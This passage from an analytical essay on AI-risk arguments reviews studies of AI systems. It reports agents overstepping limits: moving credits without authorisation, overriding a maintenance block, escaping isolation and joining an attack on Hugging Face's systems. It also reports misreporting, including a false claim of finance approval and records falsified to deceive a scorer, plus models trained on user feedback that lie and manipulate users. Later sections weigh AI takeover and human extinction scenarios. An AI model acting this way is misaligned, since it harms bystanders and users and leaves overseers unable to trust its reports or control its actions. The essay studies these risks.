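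Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues then used AI models to review the records of the 86 runs and found a real shortcut in 83. In 74 of these the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or a similar document before it acted. In one blocked run of the credits task, a team was left 500 credits short, and GLM-5.1 transferred the credits from another team and said that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 had the same shortfall but reported it and left the job unfinished. In a few runs, agents also gave false accounts of what they had done. Gemini Flash, for example, said that finance had approved an unauthorised transfer.

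A follow-up with the two Gemini models tested simple remedies on the three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts, all with the official route blocked. Without a remedy, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Three remedies each reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the agent to report obstacles instead of breaking policy, stating the rule in the prompt, and giving the agent an approved way to record that it was stuck, which counted as completing the job. One agent used this last option only after it had overridden the maintenance block and finished the release. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that some agents break rules because no permitted action counts as completing the job.

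The models may have behaved well because they knew they were in a test, though only 11 of the 1,680 records clearly show a model suspecting one. In one, Gemini Pro reasoned, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." Agents also took the shortcut slightly more often when they were told in the scenario that someone was watching (6 runs versus 4), the opposite of what a system hiding bad intentions would do. But that difference is far too small to establish anything, and a model might have suspicions that it doesn't write down.

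Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of long-term planning against users, and they warn that their results don't confirm the thesis of instrumental convergence. That thesis is about what agents would do across a wide range of final goals, whereas these agents all had a short job that someone else had chosen. With a superintelligence, the most worrying case is one where breaking the rules would bring an enormous gain and nobody could undo the result. Whether an agent moves 500 credits doesn't show how it would behave in that case.

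### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on a much longer test, a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, when about 700 of them joined an attack on the real systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why, and published their results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

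OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. Many had exercises that were unintentionally impossible to solve. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any exercise without doing it, but they expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. Hundreds of them therefore tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to deceive it, and this effort led to the attack.

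METR used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in information about the scorer or access to it, and this was the main motive for about 60. About 30 were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. The investigators had little time to check the classifications, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The agents were worried about a scorer that would check how they got their answers, but OpenAI had never set one up, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

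Defenders of the argument can cite nearly every step of this as support. Nobody told the agents to attack anyone. They had an ordinary objective, a passing score, and they looked for information, credentials and control over computers because these seemed likely to help. Of the 100 agents, 66 expressed a general interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, beyond any particular use for them. Hugging Face was a bystander whose interests their objective left out, like the river beside the paperclip factory. Many agents knew they were going too far. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Social Europe reported that a minority refused to take part, but METR found that ethical hesitation very rarely limited what agents did.

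Critics can use the same facts. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they wanted lasting power over anybody. Several agreed to end their own runs early or wreck their own exercises so that others could learn something, risks that an agent trying to survive would avoid. One of them, which had a large budget left, concluded, "Sacrifice rational." These sacrifices are weaker evidence than they seem, because many of the volunteers believed that their own score was already lost and so had little to give up. But METR also found agents working for the benefit of their "peers" with no clear gain for their own task, which doesn't fit an agent that maximises its own score.

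In a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They falsified parts of their own records, but they did so to deceive the scorer. They showed little sign of a plan against the people running them, which is relevant to the idea that systems behave well only until they can win. The false records could still have misled anyone who later relied on them.

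Another investigator, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot. A reader of that post suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task and found that hiding information or influencing the evaluator could help. The two views are closer than they appear, because an agent that tries very hard to complete a task and treats everything else as a means or an obstacle is what Omohundro and Bostrom described. The critics' best point is that the agents' aim was limited and would have ended with the test, so a further argument is needed to show that a system would try to take control of the world.

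The incident also helps show how far we can trust the office experiments. In those, agents were most likely to break the rules when they couldn't complete the task honestly, and at OpenAI the first agents to look for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible exercises. But GPT-5.5 had taken no shortcuts in the office tasks, while a successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the attack. Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, and most of the rest came from an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Because the models and the tasks both differed, we can't tell whether the change came from training for greater persistence, longer runs or the presence of other agents. A low rate of rule-breaking by one agent working for half an hour doesn't guarantee a low rate among a thousand agents working for several days.

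METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done anything worse. We would learn most about a superintelligence from the answers to those questions. The attack also failed to get the agents what they were looking for, and Hugging Face was able to lock them out. The attack is good evidence that capable systems can pursue a proxy even when this harms a third party, but it provides almost no evidence about premise 5.

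### Do failures become more consistent or more erratic?

Viewed as a whole, the agents at OpenAI look like a single determined optimiser, but they also raised false alarms, crashed their own machines and spent days trying to fool a check that nobody had set up. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) asks whether more capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose failures serve no goal.

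They measure this by giving a model the same task many times and dividing its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. *Incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose an agent fails two of a programming task's ten automatic checks on each attempt. If it always fails the same two, the error is 0.2, all of it from bias, and the incoherence is zero. If it fails a different two at random each time, it passes any given check 80% of the time. The squared bias is 0.2², or 0.04, and the variance is 0.16. The total error is still 0.2, but the incoherence is 80%.

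Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were considerably more incoherent but about equally accurate, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample to a question about being disconnected, which suggests that it had no settled attitude to shutdown.

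The effect of size was less clear. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors of every kind. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

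This is a problem for premise 1. If failures keep becoming more erratic as tasks get longer, a system that tried to take over the world, which would be a very long task, might not pursue that goal consistently enough to succeed. Hägele and colleagues expect something like industrial accidents, and think consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely. They also argue that extremely few of the ways a complex system could behave would optimise one fixed quantity. But this argument also counts possibilities, so Thorstad's objection to counting possible goals applies to it too. Developers don't pick systems at random, and they have strong commercial reasons to pick ones that can stay on task.

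Incoherence is also a proportion, the share of a system's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the system becomes more dependable. If a model's error falls from 0.2 to 0.02 while its incoherence rises from 50% to 90%, its variance still drops from 0.1 to 0.018. Variance is also easier to remove than bias. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to a question divided the variance by the number of answers and left bias unchanged. If the agent in the example above were answering questions, averaging eight attempts would cut its variance from 0.16 to 0.02 and its incoherence from 80% to a third. Hägele and colleagues point out that this is seldom possible for actions in the world, which an agent usually can't undo and retry. A capable agent could still check its plans before acting on them.

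A further problem with treating variance as a lack of purpose is that the measure compares separate attempts, and a system could steadily pursue a different goal in each one. In one run in a thousand, it might then pursue a terrible goal with great skill. That might be a rare nuisance with a chatbot, but a single such run could be catastrophic if the system were powerful enough to satisfy premise 5.

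The models in these experiments all date from 2025. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with a clear right answer because they can't measure bias without one. As a result, their experiments could hardly detect the fault that matters most to premise 2, an objective that differs from what people want. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a part that comes from failing to pursue the training objective and a part that comes from having the wrong training objective. Greater capability shrinks the first part along with the variance, but not the second. They worry that the second part would come to dominate where developers have specified the objective badly, and, like the defenders of the argument, they conclude that research on badly specified goals deserves more attention.

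## How much regard for people would be enough?

The paperclip maker gives people no weight, but a real system might have more than one goal. AISafety.info's *Different goals may bring AI into conflict with us* describes a robot that cares only about peeling oranges, and a reader asked why it couldn't have a secondary goal of not harming people. If a misaligned superintelligence took control and cared about people very slightly, their survival would depend on how much it had to give up to spare them.

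### What it costs to leave the Earth its sunlight

A superintelligence that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of machines that collects nearly all its light. The Earth would freeze unless the system left a gap. The share of the Sun's output that would pass through the gap is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit. With the Earth's radius r and its distance from the Sun d in metres, this is

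πr² / 4πd² = (6.37 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion.

People sometimes infer from such figures that superintelligences would leave us alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replied that the same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he is rich. If he did send it, it would be because he wanted to. Yudkowsky added that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion of us need only 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A system that wanted people alive could therefore keep them alive even in a far smaller solar system.

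Readers of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which is more than a million times $77. But he chose the causes himself, and they covered few of the things that $77 could buy. Another reader made the better objection that the analogy answers only those who think the size of the solar system is enough to protect us, and doesn't show that a superintelligence would have no wish to spare people.

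To see how strong that wish would have to be, suppose the system assigns a weight w to human survival and the remaining weight, 1 − w, to the share of the Sun's output it can use for other things. It will leave the gap if w is above a threshold of about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or roughly one in two billion.

Even with a weight of one in a trillion, the system might look for a way to keep people alive with fewer resources. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, or 48 kilowatts per person, which is roughly twenty times current energy use. That could power many sealed habitats, but it wouldn't keep the Earth's oceans from freezing.

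The system might also want the Sun's matter. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the physical limits on computing depend on mass and energy, and that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. If the system took the Sun apart, it would have to light the Earth some other way. If it did this by fusing hydrogen, a billion years of artificial sunlight would use up only about four trillionths of the Sun's mass. But someone would have to build the lamp and keep it running, so people would need the system to look after them, not merely leave them alone.

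### Why sparing people could cost much more at first

A Dyson sphere would come late in the system's expansion. Before that, the system would depend on the Earth's matter and energy, as people do. The Earth receives a negligible share of the Sun's output, but that share is nearly all the sunlight a system confined to the Earth could collect.

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argued that an indifferent system would use the living world as fuel. He recalled, without rechecking it, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. He thought even a head start of about ten days would be worth having, because it would let the system reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range.

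Limiting heat would probably be a larger sacrifice. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. If industry released sixty times as much, its waste heat would equal about 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which would eventually warm the planet by roughly 2°C. A system that started with humanity's present power supply and doubled it every week would pass that point in about six weeks. To keep the Earth habitable, it would then have to slow down or move its growth into space. Commenting on Soares's post, Christiano guessed that this would delay the system by closer to a month than a year, and that it would lose between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources by sparing people.

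That estimate assumes a patient system. If the system cares equally about each of the next ten billion years, it loses about one part in 120 billion of the total value by waiting a month. If it values everything 1% less for each year of waiting, it loses about one part in 1,200, which is nearly two million times the share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt adds that impatience would also make a takeover less likely. A system that wanted quick results would gain less from a long struggle for control and would have more reason to accept a deal with people.

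Competition could greatly increase what an AI would have to give up to protect people. Suppose two AI systems of equal size are both doubling their industry every week, and one of them pauses for four weeks to protect the Earth. The other is then sixteen times as large, so the first system's share of their combined industry falls from 50% to about 6%. A regard for people of one part in a billion would never justify such a loss. The two systems could avoid it by agreeing to slow down together, but they might not trust each other enough. Christiano thought conflict of this kind was the most likely reason humanity would die out after an AI takeover.

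The takeover itself might also kill people, especially if the system were not much stronger than they were. Suppose a plan that spares people has a 98% chance of success and a plan that kills most of them has a 99% chance. The gentler plan would sacrifice 1% of everything the system hopes to gain, so a regard for people of one part in a billion would be about ten million times too weak to justify choosing it. A system with overwhelming power would have less need to make such a choice. One commenter on Soares's post observed that it could assign several superintelligent guards to every person without using many more resources than it would need to feed that person.

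### Would a trained system care a little?

Christiano argued in an exchange with Soares that trained systems might well have some kindness, by which he meant a willingness to use resources to help weak agents get what they want. People have some of this kindness, since we spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's income, or about $100 a year, on protecting the environment and on other creatures. Christiano estimated that we would give well over a millionth of our resources to whatever weak agents existed. Humans are the only example we have of highly intelligent minds, so he found it striking that anyone could be confident that an AI system would be a million times less kind.

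The obvious objection is that people also kill animals in huge numbers for food. Christiano's answer, speaking of cows, was that we kill animals when it helps us get something else we want, but not for arbitrarily tiny benefits. This describes people's behaviour fairly, and it shows how little such kindness would protect us. It would help if sparing people took a billionth of the system's resources, but probably not if it meant losing a race.

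Yudkowsky thinks human kindness is probably a product of our particular history. For example, our ancestors had to trade favours, and they used their own feelings to model other people's. Christiano replied that if ten separate accidents made people kinder, other minds would probably have had some accidents that made them kinder too. AI systems learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and developers reward the systems for at least appearing kind. Developers are also deliberately trying to make AI kind, whereas human kindness evolved without anyone aiming for it.

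He found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped us when we were not very clever, and stopped selecting for anything new long before we could work out when kindness was a waste. But developers keep training AI systems as they become more intelligent. If kindness lowered a system's score often enough, training would eventually remove it, though it would put almost no pressure on a preference too small to affect the score.

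Both sides argue from the idea that a trained system would have many different desires. Yudkowsky argued that if training gave a system a hundred of them, at least one would probably have no upper limit, and that one would be enough to make the system want all the sunlight. Christiano argued that the more varied a system's desires are, the more likely it is that some of them are kind. If each of a hundred desires had an independent 5% chance of being unlimited and a 5% chance of being kind, the system would have about a 99% chance of having at least one of each. It would then want the whole Sun and also have some wish to spare us, so what it did would depend on how much it would have to give up to spare us and on exactly what its kind desire was for.

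### Concern for a distorted idea of people

Soares accepted that people might have an enjoyable future if a system spent a trillionth of its resources on them in precisely the right way. He doubted that it would, because a system can care about "the preferences of weak agents" in many ways. If it granted everyone's wishes, only the most careful people might come through unharmed. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up.

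The system might also prefer to use the same resources for something else. Soares said that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if he could spend the same $5 on helping fish to develop into creatures that understood friendship. Similarly, a system might set aside a small share of its resources for "something like people" and use it on beings that need fewer resources than we do or fit its idea of a person more closely. The fact that sparing us would take few resources would not protect us, since the replacements would also take few. This applies Yudkowsky's claim about the fragility of value to a single small desire.

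Christiano thought this made ordinary decency sound much harder than it is. Someone who tries to help another creature and finds that it hates the help will usually try something else. Respecting people's preferences often means leaving them some control over their own lives, and a system would not need a perfect theory of human wishes to learn that we don't want to be killed. This reply seems strong if the system cares about the people who already exist. It is weaker if the system only wants the world to contain something like people, because then it has no reason to consult the ones already here.

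The exchange moved Soares slightly towards the view that a system with more or less random drives might keep existing people and, in his words, "warp them in some direction it prefers" instead of killing them. Another participant asked why a system with a trillionth part of kindness couldn't also have a trillionth part of cruelty. Christiano agreed that a system might have preferences about people that conflicted with their own, but he thought spite was less likely because an AI system gains little from it during training.

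Greenblatt also considers whether a system might spare people because someone else wants them alive. A system that expected to meet aliens might keep people because the aliens could pay for them. Some writers extend this to *acausal trade*, in which two agents who can never communicate each do what the other would want because each predicts that the other will do the same. Soares thought it plausible that a system would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he pointed out that most people would call this dying. The system would also have to care about such deals, which Greenblatt says is not obvious.

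### Greenblatt's estimates

In a comment on Soares's post, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill more than 99% of people. He later lowered this to about 20%. In the 2025 notes, which he called low-effort and very speculative, he estimated that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all people on average.

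He explains those figures in the notes. He thought it about 85% likely that the system would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. If it did, he thought it about 20% likely that the motive would fail to protect them, because of impatience, competition or some other problem. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore about 70%. He also gave the system a 30% chance of a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of its resources. With this included, he put the chance of extinction through industrial growth at 15%. The rest of the 25% comes mainly from killing during or soon after the takeover, and from systems that actively want to kill people or to alter them in ways they would consider as bad as death.

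The result depends heavily on the 85% chance that the system would care at least a little. A reader of Redwood Research's post put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%. Using 15% instead lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from about 70% to 12%. The reader argued that if developers had made a system care about people for their own sake, they would probably have prevented the takeover as well. This argument assumes that a little concern is nearly as hard to produce as full alignment, which Soares also believes and Christiano denies. No experiment has measured how much regard a trained system would retain once it no longer needed people, so the figures are best read as each writer's judgement.

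Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about the figures should make little difference to what anyone does. People would have lost control of their future in either case, and a one in four chance of extinction is already appalling.

### Could people pay their way?

People might still survive under a system that had no regard for them by being useful to it. The economist David Ricardo's principle of *comparative advantage* seems to support this hope. Under this principle, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, provided their relative costs differ.

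In Yudkowsky's example of two countries, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for each. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both have the same amount of food as before, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45. Sylvania gains from the trade even though it is slower at making both foods.

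But the principle assumes that both parties go on existing, and it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on. Suppose that in a day a machine can produce 1,000 designs or 100 parts, and a person can produce 1 design or 10 parts. To make one part, the machine gives up 10 designs and the person gives up only a tenth of a design, so the person should make parts. If they trade at 5 designs per part, both gain, as Ricardo's principle predicts. The person earns 50 designs a day instead of 1, and the machine gets ten parts for half the designs it would have given up to make them.

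But the machine could have made those ten parts itself in a tenth of a day, so a person's daily wage can't be worth more than a tenth of a machine's daily output. Growing food for one person now takes about 0.2 hectares of cropland. Solar panels on the same land might supply 80 kilowatts on average, enough to run 80 machines that use a kilowatt each. An indifferent system would therefore gain at least 800 times as much from the land as from the person's work. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land.

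People who owned the land could grow their own food or live very well on the rent. Their survival would then depend on whether the system respected their property. Comparative advantage gives it no reason to do that, though it might have other reasons. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Matthew Barnett objected that taking people apart for their atoms has drawbacks beyond the technical difficulty. People would fight back, he said, legal institutions would obstruct the system, and other agents would learn not to trust it. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he compares AI systems to genetically engineered humans, who might become cleverer than everyone else but would, he expects, mostly work within existing institutions instead of overthrowing them.

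Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein turned this thought into a legal proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), arguing that AI systems should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already do. Without such rights, people can switch an AI off or take whatever it has, so it has little to lose by attacking them. People know this, so they have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein called this a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off at peace. They thought a right not to be mistreated would change little, but economic rights would let both sides profit from a long series of small exchanges, which a war would end.

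The following made-up payoffs show how this could work.

| What one side does | Its payoff if the other keeps the peace | Its payoff if the other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the peace, without trade | 10 | 0 |
| Keeps the peace, with trade | 30 | 0 |
| Attacks | 12 | 4 |

Without trade, attacking is better in both columns. With trade, a side that expects peace gets 30 by keeping it and 12 by breaking it, so peace can last. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, so peace is not guaranteed. The law would have to convince each side that the other intended to keep its promises.

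This is a good reason to consider such rights while people and AI systems still need each other. A superintelligence that already had control would face different payoffs. It might gain 100 from an attack that people could not resist, and almost nothing from trading with them. The same rights would let AI systems build up wealth, which could bring them closer to that kind of control. And if several superintelligences wanted to protect their property from one another, they could agree on rules that left people out. A reader of Yudkowsky's post asked how a society could respect dogs' property rights when anyone could trick a dog out of everything it owned. People might likewise keep their legal rights and still lose their land through a series of valid contracts.

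### Survival and a good life

A superintelligence could spare people and still leave them little say over the future. The reader who doubted Greenblatt's 85% imagined a system that loses 1 point for every person it kills, gains 10 for each star people use, and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. It would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people, but it would never give them a star to use as they liked. People might live comfortably under such a system for as long as the Earth lasted, with no say in what happened anywhere else.

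A greater regard for people would not necessarily solve the problem either. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans whose purpose is to do what ants want, and describes the results in invented memoirs. In the first, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters but never study the world beyond these tasks, so when a disease strikes the colonies, they don't know what to do. In the second, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm them across much of the land and release them beside the ants to make sure there are always more to kill.

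Later memoirs try to correct these faults with tighter rules. Humans who may only give information can tell the ants where food is but can't explain an infection. Others may act only in ways that ants would recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use a fungicide that would save it. In another memoir, humans treat the anthill as sacred and spread through the galaxy to defend it, while the ants stay on Earth exactly as they were, unaware of other planets they might have liked to live on. Finally, a council of humans debates what ants would want if they could understand physics, and sends some ants off at close to the speed of light based on a disputed theory.

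These humans care about ants, and most of them devote far more than a billionth of their resources to them. They fail because ants have no concepts for most of what humans could do for them. Conitzer does not conclude that aligning a very capable system is hopeless, and he notes that many researchers may have in mind a system much closer to us in ability than we are to ants. Unlike ants, people can also say what they object to and ask questions about an offer. A system that left us the Earth and asked before it changed anything would avoid the anteater farms. But it might also let us die of something it could have cured, if we could not understand the cure well enough to accept it.

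## Could an optimiser change what people value?

Asking people before changing anything protects them only as long as the system does not influence their answers. A system scored on a proxy objective, such as people's satisfaction or approval, can raise its score either by giving them what they want or by getting them to want something it can supply more easily.

Imagine a video service with a viewer who likes long documentaries. It has only a few good ones, but a huge supply of clips of strangers quarrelling. If it shows her the best documentaries it can find, her satisfaction is 0.6 at each step, or 6.0 over ten steps. It can instead spend two steps showing her clips she rates at only 0.3, until her tastes shift, and then score 0.9 on each of the remaining eight. That comes to 7.8, so a service that maximises satisfaction over ten steps will change her tastes. Judged by her original tastes,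 each of those eight steps is worth 0.2, and the second plan totals only 2.2.

The incentive to change her tastes depends on how far ahead the service plans. Over n steps, serving her tastes scores 0.6n and changing them scores 0.9n − 1.2. The two are equal at four steps, and each step after that adds 0.3 to the advantage of changing them. Training that tries many sequences of videos and keeps the ones that score best could lead the service to change her tastes without anyone at the company intending it.

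Russell's uncertain machine asks people before it acts, but even that safeguard would protect nobody if the machine could make them content to say yes.

### Whose preferences should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) extends the Markov decision process, the model behind Turner and colleagues' theorem, to cover this problem. In the extended model, a person has a cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they rate what happens. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so two states may rate the same event differently. The system's actions can change the person's state as well as the rest of the world. If no plan is best according to every state the person could reach, someone has to decide which state's ratings should count.

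In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now rates being shown them at −100 and never wants it to happen, even if he later becomes a believer. Once he believed them, he would rate it at +100 and always want more.

Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them. It loses 100 by converting him and then gains 100 at every later step, so conversion gives a higher total from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained over many steps work roughly like this, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment. They also proved more generally that if a system can permanently change someone from one state to another, and the change would raise the person's average rating in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to make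 it. The video service meets this condition, since 0.9 is more than 0.6.

Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait gets a high rating now but makes users trust the service less later. A system that looks only one step ahead will keep choosing it because it doesn't account for the lost trust.

The system could instead use Bob's final preferences to judge everything that happened, since people often understand their lives better in hindsight. The system then scores better by converting Bob even if there is only one step, because Bob, now a believer, also rates his own conversion. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. A chatbot can get a better rating by flattering the reader or hiding information.

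Using Bob's initial preferences would protect him if he started out as a sceptic. But if he started out as a believer, the system would keep him one, and would convert him back if he began to doubt. Initial preferences can also give a system a reason to change someone. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that judges by his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he now rates every step at −10.

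Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found faults in all of them. The most cautious one allows a plan only if every self the person could become would rate it at least as highly as having no system. Under this rule, the video service could not change its viewer's tastes if her original self would rate ten steps without the service above 2.2. But in Bob's case the rule stops the system from doing anything. Carroll and colleagues suspect there is no neat solution, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

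### Does training for approval lead to manipulation?

In simulations, optimisers do change what users prefer. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper that Carroll and Russell wrote with two others, compares an ordinary recommender with one that is penalised for shifting users' preferences. The ordinary one scored 7.49 by the preferences users had at the time, but −0.08 by the preferences they had started with. The penalised one scored 5.28 by users' preferences at the time and 6.21 by their original ones. The penalty lowered the score that the system was trying to maximise by about 30%, but prevented nearly all of the loss by users' original standards. Because the users were simulated, the size of the effect depends on what the researchers assumed about how tastes change.

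In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues found similar behaviour in a language model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users wanted a ticket but the booking tool failed. The model learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to make the trip seem less attractive, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

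In another setting, users talked to the model about problems such as the temptation to take drugs. Even when only 2% of these users would reward it for encouraging the habit, the model learned to recognise that 2% from what they said about themselves. It encouraged them and behaved well with everyone else, so a company that checked its average behaviour could easily miss the problem. Adding safety examples to the training helped little. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

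Real users' ratings create some of the same incentive. *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic, includes an analysis of more than 500,000 conversations that users of its Claude models had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, or in which they handed moral judgements or personal decisions over to Claude.

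Instead of training on raw approval, developers often use a *preference model*. It learns to predict which answers people would prefer, then scores the chatbot's answers during training. The researchers used 360 artificial prompts to test a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest neither increased nor reduced the risky behaviour much. This suggests that better feedback can weaken the incentive for such behaviour, although it did not make the chatbot avoid it.

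The effect of recommender systems on real people is much less clear. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites several randomised trials that found *echo chambers*, in which a system keeps recommending one agreeable view until users' opinions harden. It also cites studies with opposing findings, and reports that systematic reviews have reached no definite conclusion. According to *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), the effects of news recommenders depend on how the system works and on what users were already inclined to think.

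For *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), Liu, Shivaram and colleagues built a political news recommender that showed users which interests it had inferred and let them adjust its recommendations. Compared with an ordinary interface, it helped people realise that they were in a filter bubble, but its effect on what they read varied with their preferences. What people read is only indirect evidence of their tastes. These studies are compatible with large effects over many years, but they don't show that recommenders have already remade people's tastes.

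### Changed opinions or changed values?

An opinion is easier to change than a value. *Who's in Charge?* uses "values" to mean the deeper principles that guide a person's judgements across many situations. Someone who values fairness might come to support a new tax after learning who pays the existing ones, without any change in their values.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human.

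The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win a £1,000 prize. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat on a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence.

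The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they could provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human length and speed, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

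In September 2026 the researchers contacted the same people again, and 2,782 from the first three experiments rated the proposals once more. After five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked about Save the Children received a new bonus about four and a half months later, and neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

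These experiments therefore changed people's opinions, but most of those opinions later changed back. They are weaker evidence about a system that someone talks to every day. If ten conversations each shifted someone's opinion by a lasting 1.9 points, the total would be 19, but the effect might level off after the first few. Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future work. They also told the AI systems to persuade, so the results show what such systems can do on request, not how often they influence people as a by-product of seeking approval.

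### Signs of influence in ordinary conversations

*Who's in Charge?* examined everyday use by having AI models classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Users systematically handed over their moral judgement in fewer conversations, but still in more than one in 10,000. These users kept asking Claude whether they or their partners were in the wrong, and seldom disputed its answer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

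The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude confirmed. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude wrote and then regretting it. They found no conversation in this sample that showed a user making a moral judgement at odds with their own values.

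They warn that such cases may still happen, because the method works only if users reveal the problem in the same conversation. It would be particularly bad at finding a complete change of values, because the viewer who now loves clips of quarrels has nothing to regret and her judgements match her current tastes.

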